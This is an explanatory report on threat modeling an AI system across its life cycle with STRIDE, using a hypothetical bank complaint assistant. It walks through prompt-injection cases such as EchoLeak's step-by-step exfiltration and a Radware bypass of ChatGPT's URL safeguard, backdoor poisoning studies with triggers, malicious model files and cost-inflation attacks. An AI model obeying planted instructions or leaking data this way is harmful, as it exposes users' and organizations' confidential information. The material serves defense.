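- Sensitive data disclosure is exposed when the model reveals the data, which is harm.

For the bank's letter, "exposed" would cover the stranger's late appeal, the misleading reply to the other customer and the engineer's discovery, although the discovery came at a later stage than the other two.

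The map also marks the components of a system rather than the stages of its life. Google Cloud groups these components into data, infrastructure, model and application. Training data mostly matter in development, but storage can't be tied to one stage, because the bank stores letters and weights from the first day of development until somebody deletes them. The risk closest to retirement is excessive data handling, or keeping or using data beyond permitted limits. Google recommends automatic archiving and deletion, and alerts about models trained on outdated data. A bank that followed this advice would have less to delete at retirement, but it couldn't use the map to determine when a system had reached that stage.

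### The case for one category per stage

AWS gives no reason for matching each stage with a single category, but there is a reasonable argument for it:

1. Teams overlook whole stages of a system's life unless something prompts them to look.
2. People remember and use a short list more readily than a complete one.
3. Each stage has one category that matters most there.
4. A team that starts with that category will go on to notice the stage's other threats.

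Teams may well overlook stages. Security assurance specialists wrote AWS's three versions, and two of those still leave retirement without a threat. The student experiments with STRIDE are weaker support because they show that analysts miss many threats but did not measure whether analysts miss stages.

Short lists also have a good record in this field. STRIDE is itself a short list. O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, a chapter of Shostack's book on threat modeling, presents it as a mnemonic that helps developers identify the kinds of attack software tends to experience. The bank's diagram produced 56 threats even without counting the arrows, and a busy team might well prefer a list of seven. But people can only memorize a list that stays the same, and AWS's post offers three different ones. None of the student experiments compares a short list of stages with a full one, so we can only guess how much the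 shorter list would help.

STRIDE has six categories and the life cycle has seven stages, so if each category appears only once, at least one stage has no leading category. AWS's first two versions leave out retirement, and the third fills the gap at re-evaluation with drift. Listing a category twice, such as disclosure at both monitoring and retirement, would solve this.

A bigger problem is that the leading category depends on the system. Denial of service may be the main worry for a public chatbot that anyone can flood with prompts. Only complaint handlers use the bank's assistant, but it reads letters from strangers, so prompt injection probably deserves more attention. Some safeguards also apply at more than one stage. A table of security controls in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* marks identity and access control at all four of its stages (design, develop, deploy and operate). These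 controls protect against impostors, so spoofing is presumably a threat at every stage too.

The weakest step is the assumption that one threat leads a team to the rest. People can also treat a prompt as the limit of what they need to check. Limited prompting by STRIDE per element is one possible reason why students in two experiments found fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats. Likewise, a team whose chart shows repudiation only at validation has little reason to look for it later. The bank's testers might confirm that the prompt log records each handler's name and mark repudiation as checked. If a software update 18 months later stopped recording the names, the engineers might miss the change because the chart would direct them to look for denial of service at that stage.

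A team can therefore open a meeting by asking about one category per stage, provided it then goes through the other five, but a list with only one category per stage is a poor record of what the team found.

### A grid of categories and stages

A fuller record is a grid with the six categories as rows and the seven stages as columns, which makes 42 cells. AWS's three versions together fill only ten of them. The idea has a precedent in STRIDE per element, which course material from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, prints as a table of crosses with up to six in a row. Crosses would not be enough here, because they would hide the difference between the four meanings. Each cell instead holds one or more letters:

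- **I** (introduction): the weakness can enter the system at this stage.
- **E** (exploitation): an attacker can use it at this stage.
- **D** (detection): somebody can notice it at this stage.
- **H** (harm): it can do damage at this stage.

A question mark after a letter means that whether the threat applies depends on how the owner built or runs the system. Rose-Hulman's table uses a question mark in much the same way, for repudiation in data stores. An empty cell means only that the analyst has no example to put there, so it is not evidence that the stage is safe.

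A row for a whole category combines many threats, so it is easier to fill in one threat at a time. The table below does this for the poisoned letter and for a customer's account number that the bank's model has memorized.

| Threat | Inception | Development | Validation | Deployment | Monitoring | Re-evaluation | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering: poisoned letter | | I | D? | | E, H | D | H |
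| Information disclosure: memorized account number | | I | D? | | D, H | | H? |

Both rows have a question mark at validation because the testers would find the wrong time limit only if they asked about appeals, and the account number only if they looked for memorized text. The second row has no E because the number can turn up in an ordinary draft without an attacker. If an attacker tried to extract it, the analyst would add an E at monitoring. Harm at retirement depends on whether anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

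Two conventions keep the grid consistent. First, the stages are those of the system under study. A flaw in the open-weight model therefore gets its I at the bank's development stage, when engineers download the weights, even though the publisher made the mistake long before. Second, the columns stand for kinds of work, not dates. A letter that arrives while the assistant is in daily use enters the model at the next retraining, so the analyst marks its I under development, to the left of the stage at which the bank received it.

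## Threats from inception to validation

Before the bank's handlers send any letters drafted with the assistant's help, managers choose a model, engineers download and train it, and testers approve it. Attackers can exploit each of these steps without reaching the live service, and some of the damage may not show for years.

### Inception: choosing suppliers and deciding what to keep

Most threats introduced at inception, before there is a model to attack, come from overlooked decisions, such as how engineers will check that a model comes from its named publisher.

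An incident from 2026 shows why that check matters. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A bank might well want to run it over 200,000 complaint letters. Somebody then uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the imitation copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the page showed more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, so an engineer who took popularity as a sign of authenticity would have chosen the fake. HiddenLayer, the security company that identified the malware on May 7, thought the figure was almost certainly inflated.

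Spoofing occurs when an impostor poses as the publisher of files that a bank needs for its AI system. The weakness arises at inception, when nobody sets a rule for verifying publishers, and the impostor exploits it during development, when an engineer downloads the files. The bank's managers can prevent this by approving an exact account name taken from the publisher's own website.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organizations to assess the risks of outside components and vet outside suppliers. It also requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash of each model component they release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. After downloading the weights, the bank's engineers would compute the hash themselves and compare it with the published one. They would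 need to get the published hash from a source the impostor does not control, because a fake page can list the correct hash of a fake file.

People can impersonate data sources too. Anyone can write to the bank and claim to be a customer. If managers decide at inception to train only on letters that staff have matched to a real account, a stranger can no longer plant text in the training data just by posting a letter. The rule would also exclude some genuine complaints, such as those from people whose applications the bank turned down.

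Decisions about records also belong at inception. ETSI includes an audit trail among its design requirements and recommends that a system's documentation state where the training data came from and how long to keep data. If the bank starts logging prompts only in the second year, it cannot recover the first year's prompts. If it sets no deletion date, it can still delete the data later, but an intruder may have copied them by then.

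Deletion does depend on deciding early to number every letter and record which training sets include it. If a customer asked the bank in the third year to remove a letter and those records didn't exist, the engineers would have about 36 checkpoints and no quick way to tell which ones were trained on it.

ETSI's guide to the life cycle could lead a team to act too late. It matches the standard's five phases to four of the seven ISO/IEC 22989 stages, leaving out inception, validation and re-evaluation. The audit-trail requirement therefore falls under development. By then, the bank's managers may already have approved a design and a budget that don't include a log.

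### Development: poisoned training data

Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual word, and the behavior it should cause.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the trigger and the behavior occur together.
3. The attacker puts the documents where a developer collects training data.
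4. The training program adjusts the model's weights to predict all of its training text, so the model learns this association along with everything else.
5. After the model's release, somebody supplies the trigger, knowingly or not.

The bank's engineer had a fair chance of noticing the invented six-month time limit in the complaint letter, because the error had no trigger and could appear whenever a customer asked about appeals.

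Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random words and word fragments.

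The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. Each model then continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the study compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the resulting text. A rise of 50 counted as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

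In STRIDE terms, the poisoning is tampering and its effect is denial of service. If a customer put the trigger in a complaint, the handler would get a useless draft. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the kind of training the bank does itself. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

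Anthropic cautioned in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that difficulty for comments on public web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through standard data-cleaning programs. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance per page of getting a comment through. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is a lot for a person but feasible for an automated program.

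In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a finished product, which Souly and colleagues had not done. Their finished product was an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made it download and run an attacker's script. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's ordinary request. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, about 500,000 documents, and used only clean data afterwards. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, which had 600 million parameters.

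An unusual string of symbols worked far worse as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, that figure fell to 1.4%. So 250 documents is not enough for every attack, and a complicated behavior that must survive later training may need far more.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. Both results may be right, because Graf and colleagues tested mostly smaller models and measured a slight preference for one company over another, with no trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that further training by trial and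 error did not reliably reduce it. The bank's fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor inherited from the model's publisher, but its engineers could not count on that.

These results also suggest that the stranger's single letter is unlikely to be enough, since the successful attacks used hundreds of documents or more. A false time limit also has to outweigh all the genuine replies that give the right one, whereas a rare trigger has no competing examples. An attacker could still reach 250 letters in three years by sending about seven a month, if the bank keeps adding new letters to the same training set.

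The best control against the invented reply is applied during development. The program that prepares the training data should accept a reply as genuine only if it matches one in the bank's record of outgoing mail. Engineers should also look for batches of similar letters and note where each letter came from and when. ETSI requires similar records for public training data because developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

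The bank cannot screen the publisher's training data, so its main protection against an inherited backdoor comes at deployment, when engineers decide what the assistant may do. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. The bank's assistant only writes drafts, so the backdoor they describe would put a strange line of code in a letter, which a handler could delete.

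### Development: model files that run code

A malicious model file can also compromise the computer that loads it, before anyone uses the model. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. The program that loads the file carries out those instructions, so an attacker can add one that runs any command, such as opening a connection to another computer.

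Some newer formats describe the model as plain data instead, and their developers present them as safer. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested this claim on Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for saving simpler models. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that each let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. In one, the attacker replaces a layer's name in the model file with the name of a Python function that runs system commands. Keras checked only that the name belonged to a function, so it ran the attacker's command while loading the model, even in its "safe mode". The developers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six flaws.

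Scanners did not reliably catch files that exploited these flaws. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test files several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. The site labeled two of the malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

They also surveyed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models, without telling them that the survey was about security. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that loaded somebody else's model. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried that the file might run harmful code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight people worried. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a site with scanners.

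The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and professional contacts. Some of the extra comfort was also reasonable, since safe mode blocks one dangerous kind of layer. But Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on the setting for protection, and compared loading an untrusted model to running untrusted code.

Malicious model files appear to be rare on public sites. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 there. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had been online undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times.

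Ali and Case's program, ModelShield, runs each model and watches what it does to the computer. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 files. That comparison favors ModelShield, because any malicious file it missed is not among the 41. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), by the Milan team that had studied Keras and Skops, took a similar approach. The team pointed out that malicious code can also run when the model answers a query or is trained further, so a check that only loads the file could miss it.

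At the bank, a malicious file would cause elevation of privilege. The attacker would gain whatever access the training job has, including to 200,000 letters, and information disclosure could follow within minutes. During development, engineers can choose a file format that holds only weights, such as SafeTensors, which is designed to prevent code from running. They still need code that defines the model's structure, and they should take it from a well-known library and keep that library up to date, which is harder for archived models. They should also first open the file on a computer with no network connection and no customer data.

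### Validation: tests that mislead

Suppose the bank's handlers grade each test draft by comparing it with the reply the bank originally sent. Anyone who can edit those reference replies can make a bad model pass. The stranger might do this without access to the bank's computers, because the test letters come from the same archive as the training letters. If several letters quoted the invented time limit and some ended up in the test set, the handlers could mark six months as the correct answer.

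This is tampering, and the control belongs at validation. Staff who know the bank's policies should write a separate set of questions and answers that includes appeal deadlines. The engineers should store the set where only a few people can change it. They should also record its hash so that testers can confirm before each round that nobody has altered it.

A test set can also leak into the training data, which inflates the model's scores because it has already seen the answers. At the bank this could happen without an attacker. The letters that engineers set aside for testing stay in the archive, and the next month's training job may collect them. The misleading scores appear at validation, but the control belongs at development, where the program that prepares the training data needs a list of letters to skip. If the test set leaks outside the bank, the threat is information disclosure,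 because the test set contains real customers' complaints. ETSI requires organizations to protect sensitive test data, like training data, against unauthorized access.

Even an intact test set can fail to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed about as well on ordinary tests as models trained on clean data. They never produced the malicious command on one set of ordinary requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on other prompts without the trigger. Testers cannot try every phrase, so a good result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

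A publisher's own test scores are even weaker evidence. The fake Privacy Filter page used OpenAI's description, so any scores in it would have been for a different model. ETSI requires organizations to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. For the bank, that means testing the downloaded weights before fine-tuning and the finished assistant afterwards.

A team can also lose track of which model its test results describe. For example, handlers might approve a version of the assistant on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer might fix a formatting problem, retrain the model and save it under the same file name, so that Wednesday's release uses the new weights. If a customer complains about a bad letter a year later, the engineer could say that the handlers approved the model, the handlers could say that they approved a different one, and nobody could prove who is right.

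This is repudiation even if everyone is honest. At validation, testers should record the hash of the weights together with the versions of the test set, the retrieval index and the assistant's standing instructions. A change to the index or the instructions can alter the drafts even if the weights stay the same. At deployment, the release program should reject any combination without a matching test result. ETSI requires version control for such assets and recommends a log of changes to the instructions and other settings.

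The test environment also creates risks. The quickest way to make it realistic is to copy the live environment, including its passwords and its service identities, the accounts that programs use to reach other systems. Test environments usually get less attention than live services, but an intruder or a malicious model file could use the copied credentials to gain privileges that the test never needed, such as access to current customers' letters.

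ETSI requires separate environments for development and fine-tuning, with as few permissions as possible. The bank should apply the same rule to test environments, which that requirement does not mention. When engineers set up the test environment at validation, they should create accounts that can access only test systems and that expire when testing ends.

Real data are harder to avoid, because testers have to compare the model's drafts with a customer's real account number to find out whether the model has memorized it. The bank could run that test inside the training environment, where the real letters already are, and use invented letters for the other tests. Invented letters are good enough for checking tone, formatting and most policy questions.

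ETSI also restricts non-public training data to training and development environments. Read strictly, this rules out part of the bank's design, because the bank trains on its past replies and also puts them in the retrieval index, which the live assistant needs. The managers would have to leave the replies out of either the training data or the index, ideally at inception, before engineers build both.

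### The bank's grid for the first three stages

The table swaps the grid's rows and columns, so each stage has one row. The letters and question marks mean the same as before.

| Stage | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | I?: no rule for verifying publishers | I: decision to train on unscreened letters | I?: no plan for logs | I?: no deletion dates or letter numbers | | |
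| Development | E?: fake publisher | I: planted letters; I?: inherited backdoor | I?: no record of which letters trained which model | I: memorized account number; H?: letters stolen by a malicious file | I?: trigger for gibberish | I?, E?: code in a model file |
| Validation | D?: new tests contradict the publisher's scores | I?, E?: altered test set; D?: planted letters | I?: test result with no model version | E?, H?: leaked test letters; D?: memorized account number | D?: trigger for gibberish | I?, E?: live credentials in the test environment |

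## Threats from deployment to re-evaluation

Once the bank's assistant is deployed, handlers use it and engineers decide each month what to change. The model can now look up real records while processing letters from strangers, and controls that worked at the first release may stop working after later updates.

### Deployment: borrowed permissions

At deployment, engineers decide what the assistant may read, what it may do and where its output goes. Attackers use those permissions once the system is running, so the weakness usually enters at deployment but is exploited during monitoring.

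EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how this works. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read like a request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts misses them.
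2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes confidential data into the web address of an image. A second filter removes ordinary links but overlooks a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. It blocks unknown websites, but the address leads through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passes the request and the data to the attacker's server.

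The attacker had no access to Copilot, and the employee did not click anything. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so anyone who controlled Copilot's instructions could reach the same data. This is elevation of privilege, followed by information disclosure. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it in June 2025, and knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

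Reddy and Gujral recommend never mixing outside text with internal documents in one prompt. The bank's assistant has to mix them, because it needs both the letter and the bank's policies to write a reply. Data could also leak more easily than through EchoLeak's image, since the draft goes to whoever wrote the letter. An attacker could hide a sentence in the letter instructing the model to quote similar cases. Unless the retrieval program blocks other customers' replies, the bank then depends on a handler noticing the extra paragraph.

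Attackers can also extract data through ordinary features. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a hidden prompt in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the day's meetings, it wrote a summary of them into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' calendar settings. Gemini could not have created the event with read-only access.

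In February 2026, someone exploited a security flaw at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Cline had set up a bot, which used Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could file a report, and the bot could run commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the bot had few permissions of its own but shared a temporary file store with the nightly job that released new versions. An attacker could inject a command through a report's title, flood the store until GitHub discarded the genuine files, and plant altered ones. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

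A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem on January 1, but Cline did not act until he made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the bot within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential. On February 17, someone used the credential that was still active to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated program. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan calls OpenClaw harmless, but the other account points out that it is an AI agent with full access to the computer. Rizwan also describes the prompt injection only as something an attacker could have done, while the other account presents it as how the credential was stolen.

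The danger came from the shared store, so a list of the assistant's permissions would have looked safe. The bank's engineers should therefore check which stores the assistant shares with more powerful programs, such as the training job.

Attackers can also use another account's permissions without injecting anything. The Hacker News reports that researchers at XM Cyber found a way for a user with minimal permissions to take over powerful service identities in Google's Vertex AI and read other people's chat sessions. Google replied that the system was working as intended. In the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, attackers who had already compromised one engineer's computer used an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' wallets, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

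Spoofing is becoming harder to define at this stage because some customers now give AI agents their bank logins. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that banks struggle to tell an agent acting for a customer from one that has exceeded its instructions. If a bank accepts complaints through its website, a correct password proves which account a complaint belongs to, but not that the customer wanted to send it.

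### Deployment: costly inputs

An attacker can slow a model down without sending much traffic, because many language models produce long reasoning before they answer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that provoke as much reasoning as possible. These questions produced six to seven times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as ordinary ones. In a simulation with answers limited to about 32,000 tokens, malicious requests made up 10% of traffic but took 64.3% of computing time, and the system could serve only about half as many ordinary requests.

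The paper also gives a ratio of 286.7 between the length of the output and the length of the question. This shows how little an attacker has to send to get a long output, but the comparison with ordinary questions is a better guide to what the attack costs the owner.

Costs can rise faster in agents that use outside tools. Each time a tool returns a result, the agent usually keeps it in the conversation, and the model reads it again at every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express this as a formula. If the first prompt has *P* tokens, each tool result has *T* tokens and the agent calls the model *N* times, the total input is

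*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2.

If the prompt is 1,000 tokens and each tool result is 2,000, ten calls use 100,000 tokens and twenty use 400,000, because each call resends all earlier results. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning long results and suggesting one more check each time. Zhang and colleagues' most expensive attack cost $3.40 for one session, compared with at most $0.025 for a harmless session. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to raise the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658.

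A spending limit is the obvious defense, but it also stops legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues' agent completed 13 of 24 ordinary tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10, and 22 when the software released more money as the task progressed.

The bank's assistant is less exposed than these agents because it calls no outside tools and a handler requests each draft. A hostile letter therefore uses some computing time on the bank's own machines, and a limit on the length of drafts keeps that time short.

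### Deployment: copying a model through its answers

Model extraction uses distillation, which AI companies also apply legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese firms' large-scale distillation of American models named six companies and listed customer-service dialogue among the skills that one of them, Alibaba, copied. Moonshot, which appears in both documents, had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

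Limits on each account do little against someone who copies a model through thousands of accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. A defender has to look for the same pattern across many accounts.

Smaller firms face the threat too. In The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google's John Hultquist warns companies that train their own models on sensitive business data. Anyone can download the model the bank started from, so a thief would gain only what fine-tuning added, which could include memorized letters. The thief would also need a handler's login, and thousands of drafts from one handler would stand out. Subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, as the advisory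 recommends, would be a bad idea for the bank because a false alarm would put deliberate errors into a customer's letter.

### Monitoring: feedback that becomes training data

If a hidden instruction leads the assistant to recommend full compensation and a handler sends the draft, the reply enters the bank's record of outgoing mail. It therefore passes the check that keeps invented replies out of the training set, and the next model is trained on it. An attacker could use prompt injection in this way to poison the training data without having access to it.

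One such reply would probably change little. An honest error could do more damage, because the assistant might repeat it in hundreds of drafts before anyone noticed. Each uncorrected draft would become another example for the next training run.

The bank can interrupt this loop by recording whether a handler wrote each reply, edited a draft or sent a draft unchanged. Engineers could leave unchanged drafts out of the training set, or have someone who knows the policies check a sample before training. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It also recommends documenting feedback as a source of training data.

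An assistant with a memory can retain planted text without retraining. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and instructed the user's assistant, for example, to remember a company as a trusted source. The count shows that companies are trying this, but it doesn't measure how often this works. The bank's assistant keeps no memory between letters, so deleting a bad letter from the archive and the index is enough until the next retraining.

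### Monitoring: drift that looks like an attack

Drift can hide an attack. If the bank introduces an unpopular fee, complaints about it will surge and trigger warnings that the incoming letters no longer resemble the training data. An engineer who expects the surge may dismiss the warnings, including one caused by a batch of planted letters.

An engineer could also mistake legitimate data for poison. If the bank extended its time limit for appeals from three months to six, drafts with the new limit could look like ones the stranger had planted. The engineer who deleted them would train the next model on an outdated rule.

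ETSI recommends analyzing logs for unexpected behavior and gives data drift and data poisoning as examples of causes, but it does not explain how to tell them apart. The bank's monthly retraining schedule helps a little because the weights stay the same between retrainings, so a mid-month change in the drafts must come from something other than retraining. Engineers can run some of last month's prompts through the current system, several times each because the output varies. If the drafts have changed, somebody or something has altered the system; otherwise, the letters are different, and the engineers should find out who sent them.

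This test does not cover slow changes across many retrainings. Suppose planted letters raise the share of drafts that recommend compensation by half a percentage point a month. If engineers compared each month only with the one before, an alarm set at two points would never go off, even though the share would rise by 18 points over three years. They would see the rise if they also compared each new model with the first approved one. Someone who knows the bank's policies would then have to decide whether the rise is justified.

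### Re-evaluation: one change, six categories

A security test covers only one combination of weights, system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions), tools and permissions. Suppose that after a year the bank lets the assistant send simple replies without a handler. The weights stay the same, but every STRIDE category needs another look:

- **Spoofing:** an impostor's letter can get an official answer that no employee has read.
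- **Tampering:** text planted in a policy document goes straight to customers.
- **Repudiation:** no handler approved the letter, so the bank needs another way to establish who was responsible.
- **Information disclosure:** nobody can remove a stranger's account number before the letter goes out.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of letters can block the outgoing mail as well as slow the assistant.
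- **Elevation of privilege:** a hidden instruction can now send mail in the bank's name.

Cline's bot was also an addition to an existing system, and it exposed credentials that had nothing to do with sorting reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had connected to services such as Gmail. After an earlier attack that hid stolen data in web addresses, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering any address it opened. A researcher at Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit and having ChatGPT spell out the data by opening them in sequence, so a test that only repeated the old attack would have missed this weakness.

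New versions can also be safer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards changed along with the model, so either or both could explain the drop. In either case, an old test result can quickly become misleading.

### Re-evaluation: edited prompts and forced upgrades

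A system prompt is easier to change than a model's weights, and an intruder may need only one command to do it. In early 2026, the security company Codewall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the agent gained read and write access to the main database through SQL injection. That database held Lilli's system prompts, so an intruder could have rewritten them for a service with more than 43,000 users.

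Codewall demonstrated the access but did not edit the prompts, and McKinsey fixed the vulnerability within a day of hearing about it. An outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. Codewall sells security testing, and the analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks it overstated what it had shown. Still, the design flaw is easy to repeat. A change log written by the bank's settings page would not record an edit made directly in the database. The assistant service should compute the prompt's hash each time it loads the prompt, and should not start if the hash differs from the approved one.

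*As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) describes vendors that withdraw models on their own timetable, leaving customers to retest their prompts and workflows. The deadline threatens availability even without an attacker. It also puts pressure on testing, because customers who have not finished in time may have to deploy the replacement anyway or lose service. If the old and new models run side by side during the move, the customer has to defend both.

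The bank avoids the deadline because it runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which the publisher cannot switch off. But it may not get security fixes once the publisher turns to newer versions. ETSI recommends that developers help their customers prepare, for instance by offering early access to new versions.

ETSI EN 304 223 also recommends that developers treat major updates as new versions and repeat their security testing, but it does not define "major". It requires organizations to repeat threat modeling for risks that arise from any new or changed setting, and developers to security-test every model they release to users. The bank counts as a developer because it adapts the model, so even a routine monthly retraining needs some testing. A reasonable reading would have the bank run a fixed set of tests each month and do a full review whenever the base model, tools or permissions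 change.

### Whether re-evaluation has threats of its own

Most threats at re-evaluation repeat earlier ones. For example, the grid already lists letters planted in a training set under development, and the same threat returns with a new training set. The re-evaluation row could be empty if the stage only repeated earlier stages.

Re-evaluation also produces a decision that an attacker can try to influence. An attacker who alters the quality measurements can persuade the bank to keep a bad model, while dozens of invented complaints about the assistant's letters might get a good model withdrawn. The bank may then restore an older checkpoint, along with flaws that its engineers had since fixed. ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state", and the bank should test an old checkpoint against recent attacks before treating it as one.

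Keeping several models in service creates another problem that testing each model alone would miss. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers took encrypted reasoning from a strong model and gave it to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all vulnerable, and the attack stopped working after the researchers reported it. A team reviewing a new model therefore needs to check what the models still running beside it can do with its data.

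These threats fit within the six existing STRIDE categories. Altered measurements are tampering, and a good model's withdrawal is denial of service. The threats still justify a separate row, because a team that only repeated its development and validation checks would not look for them.

### The bank's grid for the middle stages

The re-evaluation row includes changes the bank might approve, such as letting the assistant send letters.

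| Stage | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | I?: login shared with an AI agent | I?: system prompt with no hash check | I?: log without handlers' names | I: other customers' replies in the index | I?: no limit on the length of drafts | I: letters and instructions in one prompt; I?: store shared with the training job |
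| Monitoring | E?: agent complains without the customer's approval | E, H: planted letters; E?: edited system prompt | H?: dispute over who approved a letter | D, H: memorized account number; E?, H?: another customer's reply in a draft | E?, H?: letters that provoke very long drafts | E?: hidden instructions in a letter |
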